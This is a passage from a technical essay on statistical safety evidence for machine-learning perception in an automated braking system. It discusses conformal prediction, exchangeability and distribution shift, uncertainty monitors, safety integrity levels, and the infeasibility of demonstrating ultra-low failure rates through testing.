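*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alert during flight tests, and lets the user set the miss rate.

### A certificate with a public threshold

All these proposals require someone to decide what failure rate is tolerable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to decide. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure one. Their certificate has two stages. The authority first sets the tolerated failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the system must withstand. A tester then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher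 than the tolerated probability.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. In RoMA, the tester makes many randomly disturbed copies of a single image and records the highest confidence score the network gives a wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the normal curve to calculate how often the score would cross a failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a sample of images from one category and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far that average may be from the category's true average.

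Levy and Perl apply the scheme to an automatic braking system with a tolerated failure probability of one in a billion per operating hour. They divide this probability among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The case study contains no measurements. The certificate would also compare a limit per hour with a probability per disturbed image without converting one into the other.

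A one-in-a-billion bound depends almost entirely on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. *RoMA* (2021) gives an example with 10,000 perturbed copies of an image. The largest of 10,000 normally distributed scores typically lies just under four standard deviations above the mean, but the one-in-a-billion tail starts at six. No data reach that far, so a goodness-of-fit test cannot confirm the shape of the distribution there.

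Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores often fail the normality test when the inputs are sentences with typing errors. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is a good result for failure rates around 6 per cent, but an error of that size would be 1.7 million times the failure rate that the braking certificate allows. If the scores are not normal, the tester may narrow the range of disturbances until they are, and mark the rest as uncertified. This partly undoes the first stage, in which the authority fixed the range in advance.

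A separate problem with random disturbances is that the result depends on the kind of noise the tester chose, and real glare or dirt may behave differently. Sampling can also miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, as Levy and Perl concede. They exclude deliberate attacks because they model failures as natural accidents. This limit is legitimate for a safety certificate if the safety case deals with attackers elsewhere.

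The tools also leave out ordinary mistakes. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested a network that classified 93.7 per cent of its test images correctly. Its robustness scores ranged from 99.52 to 99.91 per cent, but the tool computes them only from images that the network classifies correctly. For the braking car, a pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear image would not count against the certificate. More data would not correct this, because the measured event differs from the one that matters for safety.

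The sample sizes are also far from adequate. Levy and Perl note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample needed to bound a failure rate at one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the figure. The simple form of the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent trials with no failures observed, which would take 73 years at a billion trials per second. An exact binomial bound would still need 4.6 billion trials.

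The published experiment used 100 images per category and tolerated an error of 5 percentage points. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of an average of 100 scores overstating the truth by that much is at most 61 per cent. Levy and colleagues report chances below 0.16 per cent because they replaced the full range with five standard deviations either side of the mean. The inequality requires limits that the scores can never cross, and limits estimated from the data don't guarantee this.

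The first stage is worth keeping even without the second. If an authority publishes a threshold in advance, a developer cannot choose a target to suit the results, and an engineer could test against the threshold with a binomial or conformal bound.

Of these proposals, only the two monitors use conformal prediction. The Fraunhofer argument uses binomial bounds and expert estimates, the Levy and Perl certificate uses a normal distribution and Hoeffding's inequality, and AMLAS does not specify a method. Levy and Perl mention conformal prediction only as future work. None of these papers describes a certified system that relies on a conformal bound.

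### Why failures are rare

Even if all six premises hold, the bound does not explain why the network seldom fails. Suppose the network judges distance mainly by how high a pedestrian's feet appear in the image. This works on flat streets, but where the road rises ahead of the car, the feet appear higher and the network overestimates the distance. A bound from a flat city may be true there, but the engineers would not know that it depends on the terrain.

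Simon Burton has argued for several years that assurance needs an account of causes. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposed a framework that combines four categories of evidence. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of both the system and its environment. Such models would support testing and allow firmer statements about whether the safety requirements are complete, neither of which statistical validation does alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone is insufficient where a system needs very high confidence.

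Defenders of statistical evidence can reply that a safety argument need not rest on a bound alone. AMLAS allows formal proofs alongside test results, and the Fraunhofer structure has a branch for good engineering practice. A causal model also improves the bound. Once the engineers suspect that slopes matter, they can collect encounters on hills and calculate a separate margin for those encounters. To do this, they need to know which features of the street could cause the network to make errors, but they don't need to understand every number inside it.

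This reply is convincing for a target like one in 1,000, which the engineers can test directly, but much less so for one in a billion, where nearly all the support would have to come from elsewhere. It also depends on the lines of support failing for different reasons. A radar that measures the distance independently adds a good deal of support, because a slope can cause errors in the camera's estimate without affecting the radar's. A formal proof about the same images that produced the bound adds less, since neither covers hills if the images contain none. The usual notation does not show this difference. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of a GSN diagram, including how to combine items of support that depend on one another, remains largely informal.

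## Exchangeability and representativeness as claims that need evidence

The braking car's 3.4-metre margin comes from 4,999 recorded encounters with pedestrians. Its 95 per cent confidence level holds only if those encounters are a fair sample of those the car will have. Statisticians have several conditions for a fair sample, and an engineer who confuses them may collect evidence for the wrong one.

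Two encounters are independent if knowing the network's error in one gives no information about its error in the other. They are identically distributed if each has the same chance of producing any given error. Exchangeability, which the conformal theorem relies on, requires only that reordering the encounters leave the joint probability of their errors unchanged. Independent and identically distributed encounters are always exchangeable, but exchangeable ones can be dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two outcomes that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the outcomes leaves these probabilities unchanged, but if the first outcome is 1, the second is 1 only a quarter of the time.

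Similar cases arise with the braking car:

| How the encounters arise | Independent | Identically distributed | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drawn at random from all city traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taken in turn from a shuffled, finite list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two from one random drive, then one from another | No | Yes | No |
| One in dry weather, then one in rain | Yes | No | No |

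In the third row, the first two encounters are similar because they share a street and a camera. Swapping the second and third encounters would separate the similar pair, so the order matters.

Representativeness is the claim that the calibration data reflect the conditions and frequencies of actual operation. Encounters recorded at random in Munich in summer are exchangeable with one another but do not represent Oslo in autumn. Conversely, video from 50 drives chosen to match a city's traffic can represent the city well, even though frames from the same drive are far from independent.

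### Why no test can settle the matter

*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) describes the most basic way to test a statistical assumption. The tester chooses in advance a set of outcomes that would be very unlikely under every distribution the assumption allows, and rejects the assumption if one of them occurs. For instance, if errors are much larger in the last 1,000 calibration encounters than in the first 1,000, the engineers can reject exchangeability. If they find no such difference, they have ruled out only large departures of that one kind.

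Some kinds of dependence cannot be detected from the data. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) notes that a single sequence cannot reveal whether data are independent and identically distributed or merely exchangeable. Suppose each shipment of camera lenses from a supplier is either all good or all poor, and every test car has lenses from the same shipment. A large error in one encounter makes it more likely that the shipment is poor, and therefore that the next encounter will also produce a large error. But the calibration data come from only one shipment, so the errors in them look like independent draws. If the test cars had good lenses and customers' cars have poor ones, no analysis of the calibration data will show it.

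A safety case also needs the recorded encounters to be exchangeable with future ones. Any finite record is compatible both with traffic staying the same and with it changing tomorrow, so the engineers have to argue from what they know about traffic and how they collected the data.

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) treats exchangeability as a judgement that depends on background information. Someone who knows which past headaches came in the morning and which in the evening would not treat them as interchangeable, but someone without that information reasonably might. A safety case cannot rely on this kind of ignorance, because if it rains more in service than it did during calibration, the margin may fail too often whether or not anyone recorded the weather.

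*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) outlines a more useful approach, which is to account for the known differences and treat only the remaining uncertainty as exchangeable. For the braking car, this means replacing one broad assumption with five narrower claims about missing conditions, the proportions of conditions, dependence between cases, leaks from training and change over time.

### Conditions nobody listed

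The engineers first have to claim that their description of the operational design domain is complete and that the calibration set covers it. Their evidence might be a catalogue of weather, road layouts and kinds of pedestrian, with recorded encounters for every entry. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid.

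Even a small gap between calibration and deployment conditions matters when the target is strict. If 1 per cent of encounters come from conditions absent from calibration, and the margin fails in all of them, the miscoverage is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the target of 0.001. If the margin fails in only a tenth of those encounters, the miscoverage is about 0.002, still almost twice the target.

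Engineers can estimate the size of the gap by sampling. If reviewers examine 2,995 randomly chosen encounters from ordinary traffic and find that the catalogue covers every one, the share of encounters with unlisted conditions is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That would limit the total miscoverage to about 0.002, which is still twice the target. The estimate also depends on the reviewers recognising unlisted conditions. The catalogue will go out of date too, because a city street is what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of object appear even inside the domain.

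### The right conditions in the wrong proportions

The sample must also contain each condition about as often as the car will meet it. Suppose rain accounts for 10 per cent of calibration encounters, and the margin fails 5 times in 1,000 in rain but only 0.56 times in 1,000 in dry weather. The overall failure rate is 0.001. If 30 per cent of encounters in service happen in rain, the rate rises to 0.0019, although the network's performance in each kind of weather is unchanged.

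The engineers can compare their logs with weather records and traffic counts, but if they check one factor at a time, they can miss errors in how the factors combine. A sample with the right shares of rain and children may contain hardly any children in rain. Random sampling from normal driving gets the combinations right on average, but test drivers usually choose their own hours and routes. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that treats many military veterans or people from rural areas.

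### Many frames from few drives

The binomial and calibration-conditional bounds assume independent cases. Frames from one drive share a street, the light and often the same pedestrian, so each additional frame adds less information than a new drive would. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative, as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

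where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same drive. With 5,000 frames, 100 per drive and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 5,000 / 20.8, or about 240.

A test with no failures on 240 independent cases supports an upper bound of only about 1.2 per cent on the failure rate, while 5,000 cases would support 0.06 per cent. With 240 cases, the conformal margin for a miscoverage of 0.001 would be infinite, because a finite margin needs at least 999. Taking 1,000 frames from each of the same 50 drives would raise the effective sample size only from 240 to 249. At 100 frames per drive, the engineers would need about 623 drives to match 2,995 independent cases.

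The formula describes how much an average varies, so it is only a rough guide to the extreme errors that set the margin. The relevant correlation is also hard to estimate, because if no drive contains a failure, the data do not show whether failures cluster. The strongest evidence is a sampling plan that takes one encounter from each drive. Even then, different drives may share a camera, a street or a labeller.

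### Leaks from training

The network must not have learned from the calibration encounters. Engineers can support this claim by splitting the data by drive and place before training, searching for duplicates and recording who had access to the calibration set. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the verification data. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) proposes building this part of the safety case in Python and Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists already use, and uses test data quality as its example. An engineer could use a notebook to repeat the duplicate search whenever the data change.

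Exact copies are easier to detect than near-copies. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) shows that when the order of the data carries no information, the only useful evidence of dependence is how often each item repeats. But two photographs of the same pedestrian taken half a second apart are different files, so counting repeats misses them. Suppose a fifth of the 2,995 encounters in a test with no failures are near-copies of training images, on which the network is certain to succeed. Only the other 2,396 encounters then provide evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.00125.

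Engineers can also leak information from the calibration data into the network. If they study the calibration failures, retrain the network to fix them and calibrate again on the same encounters, the new scores will look better than the network's performance in traffic.

### A world that changes

Finally, the claim has to remain true for as long as the car relies on it. *Local Exchangeability* (2019) gives the example of documents tagged with their publication dates, which are not plausibly exchangeable if their subject changes over time. Traffic records are also dated, so the same problem arises if traffic changes over time.

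Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, used conformal prediction to forecast electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years in the late 1990s. The intervals were supposed to cover 90 per cent of the true values but covered only 85.2 per cent. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. When the researchers shuffled the same data into random order, coverage rose to 89.9 per cent, so the loss came from changes in the data over time.

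For the car, the evidence might be several years of stable traffic records, strict control over changes to the camera and software, and an expiry date for the bound. None of these rules out a new kind of electric scooter appearing on the roads next spring. Sequential tests on operating data can detect some changes, but only after the car has begun to encounter them.

### Reweighting the calibration set

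If the engineers know how conditions in service differ from those in calibration, they can correct the margin. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that weights each calibration score by the density ratio, which is how common that kind of input is in service relative to calibration. In the rain example, each rainy encounter gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each dry one 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The method weights the new encounter by the same rule and, to be safe, treats its unknown error as infinite. The margin is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it carry at least 99.9 per cent of the total weight.

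The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a shift whose density ratio they knew exactly. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90 per cent target covered 82.2 per cent of the shifted cases, while weighted intervals covered 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases had much of the influence on the intervals. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this estimate, 5,000 encounters weighted for rain have an effective sample size of about 3,460.

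Three new assumptions come with the method:

- The engineers know the density ratio or can estimate it accurately.
- Errors under given conditions are distributed in service as they were in calibration. Rain may become more common, but it must not become harder for the network.
- Every condition in service was possible in calibration, because no weight can compensate for an encounter that the sample could never contain.

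Unlabelled images from service can help with the first assumption, but comparing densities across millions of pixel values is very hard. In practice, engineers would probably weight by a few named conditions, which brings back the risk of omitting a relevant one. Barber and colleagues also point out that the method has no coverage guarantee if there was no shift, which matters when the estimated weights are wrong.

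A strict target also limits reweighting. With 5,000 calibration encounters, if a condition is more than about five times as common in service as in calibration, a new encounter with it gets over a thousandth of the total weight. The margin is then infinite, so the car could not drive normally in that condition.

### Bounding the loss from an unknown shift

The method of Barber and colleagues does not require engineers to know the shift. It limits the damage in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent encounters, the loss of coverage is at most

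2 × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration encounter i and the new encounter, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineers fix in advance. They can give more weight to recent encounters. On the electricity data, this raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent, with slightly wider intervals. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from misses to average losses.

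If every distance is 0.01 and the weights are equal, the loss is at most about 0.02. The earlier calculation for unlisted conditions gave a smaller loss, 0.01, because it also assumed that all the calibration encounters came from a single distribution. A loss of 0.02 raises miscoverage from 0.10 to at most 0.12 for a 90 per cent interval, and from 0.001 to at most 0.021 for the braking car. Barber and colleagues warn that an additive loss can be a large increase when the target miscoverage is very low. They also give a multiplicative bound, but it requires stronger assumptions.

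To keep the extra miscoverage below 0.001, the engineers would need evidence that the distance is below 0.0005. For a feature present in about half of encounters, such as a wet road, estimating its frequency alone to that precision takes about 3.8 million observations. The requirement is just as strict for gradual drift. If each encounter has ρ times the weight of the next, ρ must be at least 0.999 for the margin at 0.001 to be finite. The bound then allows the distribution to change by at most one part in two million from one encounter to the next.

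The bound is more useful when applied to errors alone. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage can fall only if the errors change, so a change in traffic that does not affect the network's accuracy does not reduce coverage. New shop signs, for example, may alter every image without altering any distance estimate. The engineers need labelled encounters from service to know whether the errors have changed. Barber and colleagues also state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if service is nothing like the calibration data.

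### Monitors and uncertainty wrappers

The car can also check its surroundings while it drives. Satellite positioning can show whether it has left the approved city, and a light sensor can detect dusk. If a monitor detects 90 per cent of encounters in unlisted conditions and the car responds safely, the miscoverage in the earlier example falls from 0.011 to about 0.002.

That 90 per cent figure is hard to establish. The National Academies note that a monitor built with machine learning makes errors of its own, and that its measured error rate is valid only if the sample of situations outside the domain is representative. A detector of novel objects may also miss them, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task and may represent a new object in the same way as a familiar one. Developers cannot test before deployment whether the novelties they know about are representative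 of those the system will encounter.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute have built a monitor, the uncertainty wrapper, that keeps different sources of doubt apart. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe three sources:

- Model fit is the network's general ability to do the task, which ordinary testing measures.
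- Input quality covers conditions inside the domain that make the task harder, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with similar error rates, and each group gets an upper confidence bound from separate calibration data.
- Scope compliance is whether the network is operating inside its domain at all. A separate model estimates this from facts such as the car's position.

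The wrapper combines the bound on the network's failure probability with the chance that the car is outside its domain, giving one estimate for the current input. Suppose the bound for distant pedestrians in rain is 0.004 and the chance that the car is outside its domain is 0.01. If every case outside the domain counts as a failure, the total is about 0.014. An assessor can see that most of this total comes from the chance of being outside the domain, so a better network would not reduce it much.

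Even with this separation, the calibration set must still represent the domain. Estimates can also jump at the boundaries between groups, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can receive a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian images. All five reduced the jumps but were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

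A medical application shows how easily the hardest parts of the argument can be left out. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the wrapper to networks that classify blood cells. They did not build a scope model because all their samples came from the intended use, which was reasonable for the study, but a hospital would need one. Their calibration set contained about 2.3 million cells from only 33 donors. If errors on cells from the same donor had a correlation of just 0.01, the set would provide about as much information as 3,300 independent cells. Any bound that treated all 2.3 million as independent would be far too tight.

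### A domain described in human terms

A more basic objection applies to most of this evidence. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SafeComp 2024 conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain by weather, roads and road users, while a network receives only arrays of numbers. The description may therefore not capture the differences that matter to the network. Their example is a network that identified street art on a building as a bus. They expect that adding more unusual cases will close a few gaps at high cost and may create false confidence.

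If Ryan and McDermid are right, a catalogue can be complete by human standards and still miss the conditions in which the network fails. Weights based on rain, monitors that watch for fog and the factors in an uncertainty wrapper would have the same weakness. They propose investigating the trained network to find its actual domain, then designing the rest of the system to cope with the gaps. They would retrain only when a gap is serious and the system has no better way to handle it. They are unsure how feasible this is.

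Random sampling is the best reply to this objection, because the conformal theorem does not require a description of the domain. If the calibration encounters are a random sample of the traffic the car will meet, they contain street art, odd shadows and features nobody has named at their natural frequencies, and the bound holds whatever the network responds to. The objection therefore applies most strongly to data that engineers collected by working through a catalogue. But a random sample covers only the places and times it came from, so extending the bound to a new city again requires someone to judge which differences matter. The bound also applies to the average over all encounters, so it can hold even if a rare feature nearly always causes a failure.

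The other replies are weaker. Independent teams, which the National Academies recommend, can catch one another's omissions, but they all describe the world as people see it. Tests for shortcuts come closer to what Ryan and McDermid want. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing backgrounds or examining which parts of an image affect the answer, but they will find only the ones their changes happen to disturb.

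Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. This example supports their argument less well, because a person pushing a bicycle across a road is easy to describe in human terms, and a better catalogue might have included this case.

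## Coverage levels and safety integrity targets

The braking car's engineers can claim, if all their premises hold, that the 3.4-metre margin fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the target. The standards that engineers take targets from express them as failures per hour, collisions per kilometre, or letter grades for the care taken in development, so a target can rarely be compared directly with a failure rate per encounter.

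### How the standards state targets

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which covers a band of dangerous failure rates. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint the bands:

| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
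| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as many emergency shutdown systems. The hourly column is for functions that have to act more often. Emergency braking can fall under the hourly column because a car in a city may meet pedestrians several times an hour.

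The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. The final vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, now in its 2018 edition, which assigns hazards automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers rate the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of controlling it from 1 to 3. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes the full table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If late braking could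 kill (3), in a common situation (4) that a driver can normally still control (2), the total is 9, or level C.

ISO 26262 limits the hourly rate of random hardware faults but sets no such limit for software. For software, an ASIL determines which development methods engineers should use. For example, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at level D but only recommends it at level C. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 software development methods in the standard.

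ISO 21448:2022, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, has the manufacturer set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and justify it. The manufacturer can argue, for instance, that the system is at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh the new risks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes without cause. The system may do this no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of these collisions gives the minimum average distance between false alarms.

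A component with no ASIL can still need such a criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a network that checks whether a car is on an approved motorway before the driver may let go of the wheel. They rate an error at 2 on all three scales. With a total of 6, the component needs only quality management, but ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the error can cause harm and drivers cannot always control it. Abbaspour and colleagues use a target of one undesired event per million kilometres. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component and link each one to requirements on the data.

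The best-known target comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure for each critical system. Each aircraft has many critical systems. The paper also notes that the one-in-a-billion target excluded software faults.

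### Converting a coverage level

The first check is whether the bound applies to frames or encounters. Suppose the camera supplies 30 frames a second, an encounter lasts three seconds, and the margin fails on one frame in 1,000. If the timing of braking depends on a single typical frame, the failure rate per encounter is also 0.001. If a failure on any one of the 90 frames can delay braking, the rate could be as high as 0.09. The engineers avoid this problem by scoring each encounter once, at the moment the controller must decide.

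Error rates per classification and per hour are easy to confuse. Abbaspour and colleagues require their motorway check to be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The network must also produce at least five scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors over those ten hours.

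The engineers convert the failure rate per encounter to an hourly rate by multiplying it by the demand rate. At four encounters an hour, a failure rate of 0.001 per encounter becomes 0.004 per hour, or one failure every 250 hours. In the per-demand column of IEC 61508, 0.001 is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but 0.004 in the hourly column is 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level. An engineer who reads the wrong column could badly overstate what the bound supports.

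Only dangerous errors count towards the target. For late braking, these are overestimates. A two-sided conformal interval can miss in either direction, and the theorem does not determine how the misses divide. All of them might be overestimates, so the engineers cannot halve the miscoverage to get the rate of dangerous errors. The score in the running example avoids this problem by measuring only overestimates.

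ISO 21448 also takes into account that dangerous behaviour does not always cause harm. For braking without cause, engineers multiply three probabilities: that another car is close behind, that its driver then cannot avoid a collision, and that the collision is severe enough to count as harm. If the product is 0.01, the car may brake without cause 100 times as often as the criterion allows harm. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the result can be wrong if engineers overlook dependencies between events, and that the usual calculation ignores how uncertain each probability is.

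The confidence level describes only the method used to calculate the bound and is separate from the failure rate. A margin with 95 per cent coverage fails once in 20 encounters, which is far too often for a braking system. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number of failure-free tests needed to support a failure-rate bound of 0.001 from 2,995 to 4,603, but it does not make the car safer.

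The overall confidence level has to account for every number that the engineers estimate. If they have 95 per cent upper limits on both the demand rate and the failures per encounter, Betschinske and colleagues' rule guarantees only 90 per cent confidence for the product. To keep 95 per cent overall, the engineers could use 97.5 per cent for each limit, which requires 3,688 encounters without a failure for the limit on failures per encounter.

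### Borrowing a rule from sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose taking the conversion from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people around machinery. A sensor's reading varies with its surroundings even when nothing is broken, and so does a network's output. The rule is

P > 1 − L / D,

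where P is the probability that the output falls within the safe range, L is the highest allowed number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. SIL 3 corresponds to a performance class that requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is what the formula gives for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and four demands an hour.

Their example is a network that estimates distance. They assume its outputs follow a normal distribution, so the engineers can calculate P from that distribution. For the braking car, a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ would put the margin about 5.5 standard deviations above the average error. The claim would then depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, as it does in Levy and Perl's certificate.

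A conformal margin does not need that assumption, but it needs far more data. With a miscoverage of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the calibration set must contain about 40 million encounters for the margin to be finite, and about 120 million for a bound with 95 per cent confidence. At four encounters an hour, 120 million encounters take 30 million hours of driving. Testing the hourly rate of 10⁻⁷ directly would take just as long, so although the conversion makes the target easier to state, it does not reduce the driving required.

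Morikawa and Matsubara compare this rule with four other ways of fitting learned components into the standards, including a separate safety monitor and three or more redundant networks. They score each for cost and difficulty, and the sensor rule ties for best. They also concede that engineers have little experience with it and that each industry would have to discuss whether it applies. The rule does require engineers to state a demand rate, which a coverage level alone does not include.

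### Where testing runs out

The table shows how many trials in a row without a failure are needed to support each rate with 95 per cent confidence. If each trial is an hour of driving, the third column shows how long 100 cars driving day and night would take to complete them.

| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time for 100 cars | Feasible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 hours | Yes |
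| 0.001 | 2,995 | 30 hours | Yes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 12 days | Yes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 4 months | Yes, at some cost |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 3.4 years | Barely |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years | No |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 340 years | No |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 3,400 years | No |

For a fleet of this size, testing is feasible only down to about one failure in a million hours, which is the upper limit of SIL 2. A larger fleet lowers this rate only a little, since each tenfold reduction takes ten times as much driving. The statistical annex of IEC 61508 is more demanding because it uses the lowest failure rate in each band, so even SIL 1 takes 3 million hours without a failure.

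These figures also assume that the car has no failures during testing and that the system doesn't change. If the car fails even once, it has not passed. If the engineers retrain the network, they have to start testing again unless they can show the old results still apply. Prior evidence about the system can reduce the amount of testing if an assessor accepts it.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic argument about aircraft, using a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected time to the first failure in testing is over a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the target means fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs.

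They also checked whether developers could extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Speeding up the tests helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently, unlike flight controls and braking systems, which receive many a second. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take little more than a year.

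Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 and explained why debugging brings diminishing returns. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and removing each one helps less. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite evidence that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

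The standard reference for cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock. *Driving to Safety* concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted from a mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), agrees when accident-free driving is the only evidence.

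Service experience can eventually demonstrate lower failure rates than testing can. A post in the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* estimates that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have shown a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. That evidence took hundreds of millions of flight hours to accumulate, and regulators had to approve the aircraft before it was available.

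### Does software have a failure rate?

Some safety engineers object to measured failure rates for software at any level. Daniels and Tudor argue that software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic: they come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code and are present from the start. Given the same input in the same state, a program always behaves the same way, so they would describe its reliability as either 1 or 0. Integrity levels for software therefore prescribe how carefully people must develop and check it. The aviation guideline DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

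Their examples are programs that look reliable until they fail. One has a counter that works 65,535 times and overflows on the next run. Another cannot handle 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for about 35,000 hours without a fault and then fail in 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours.

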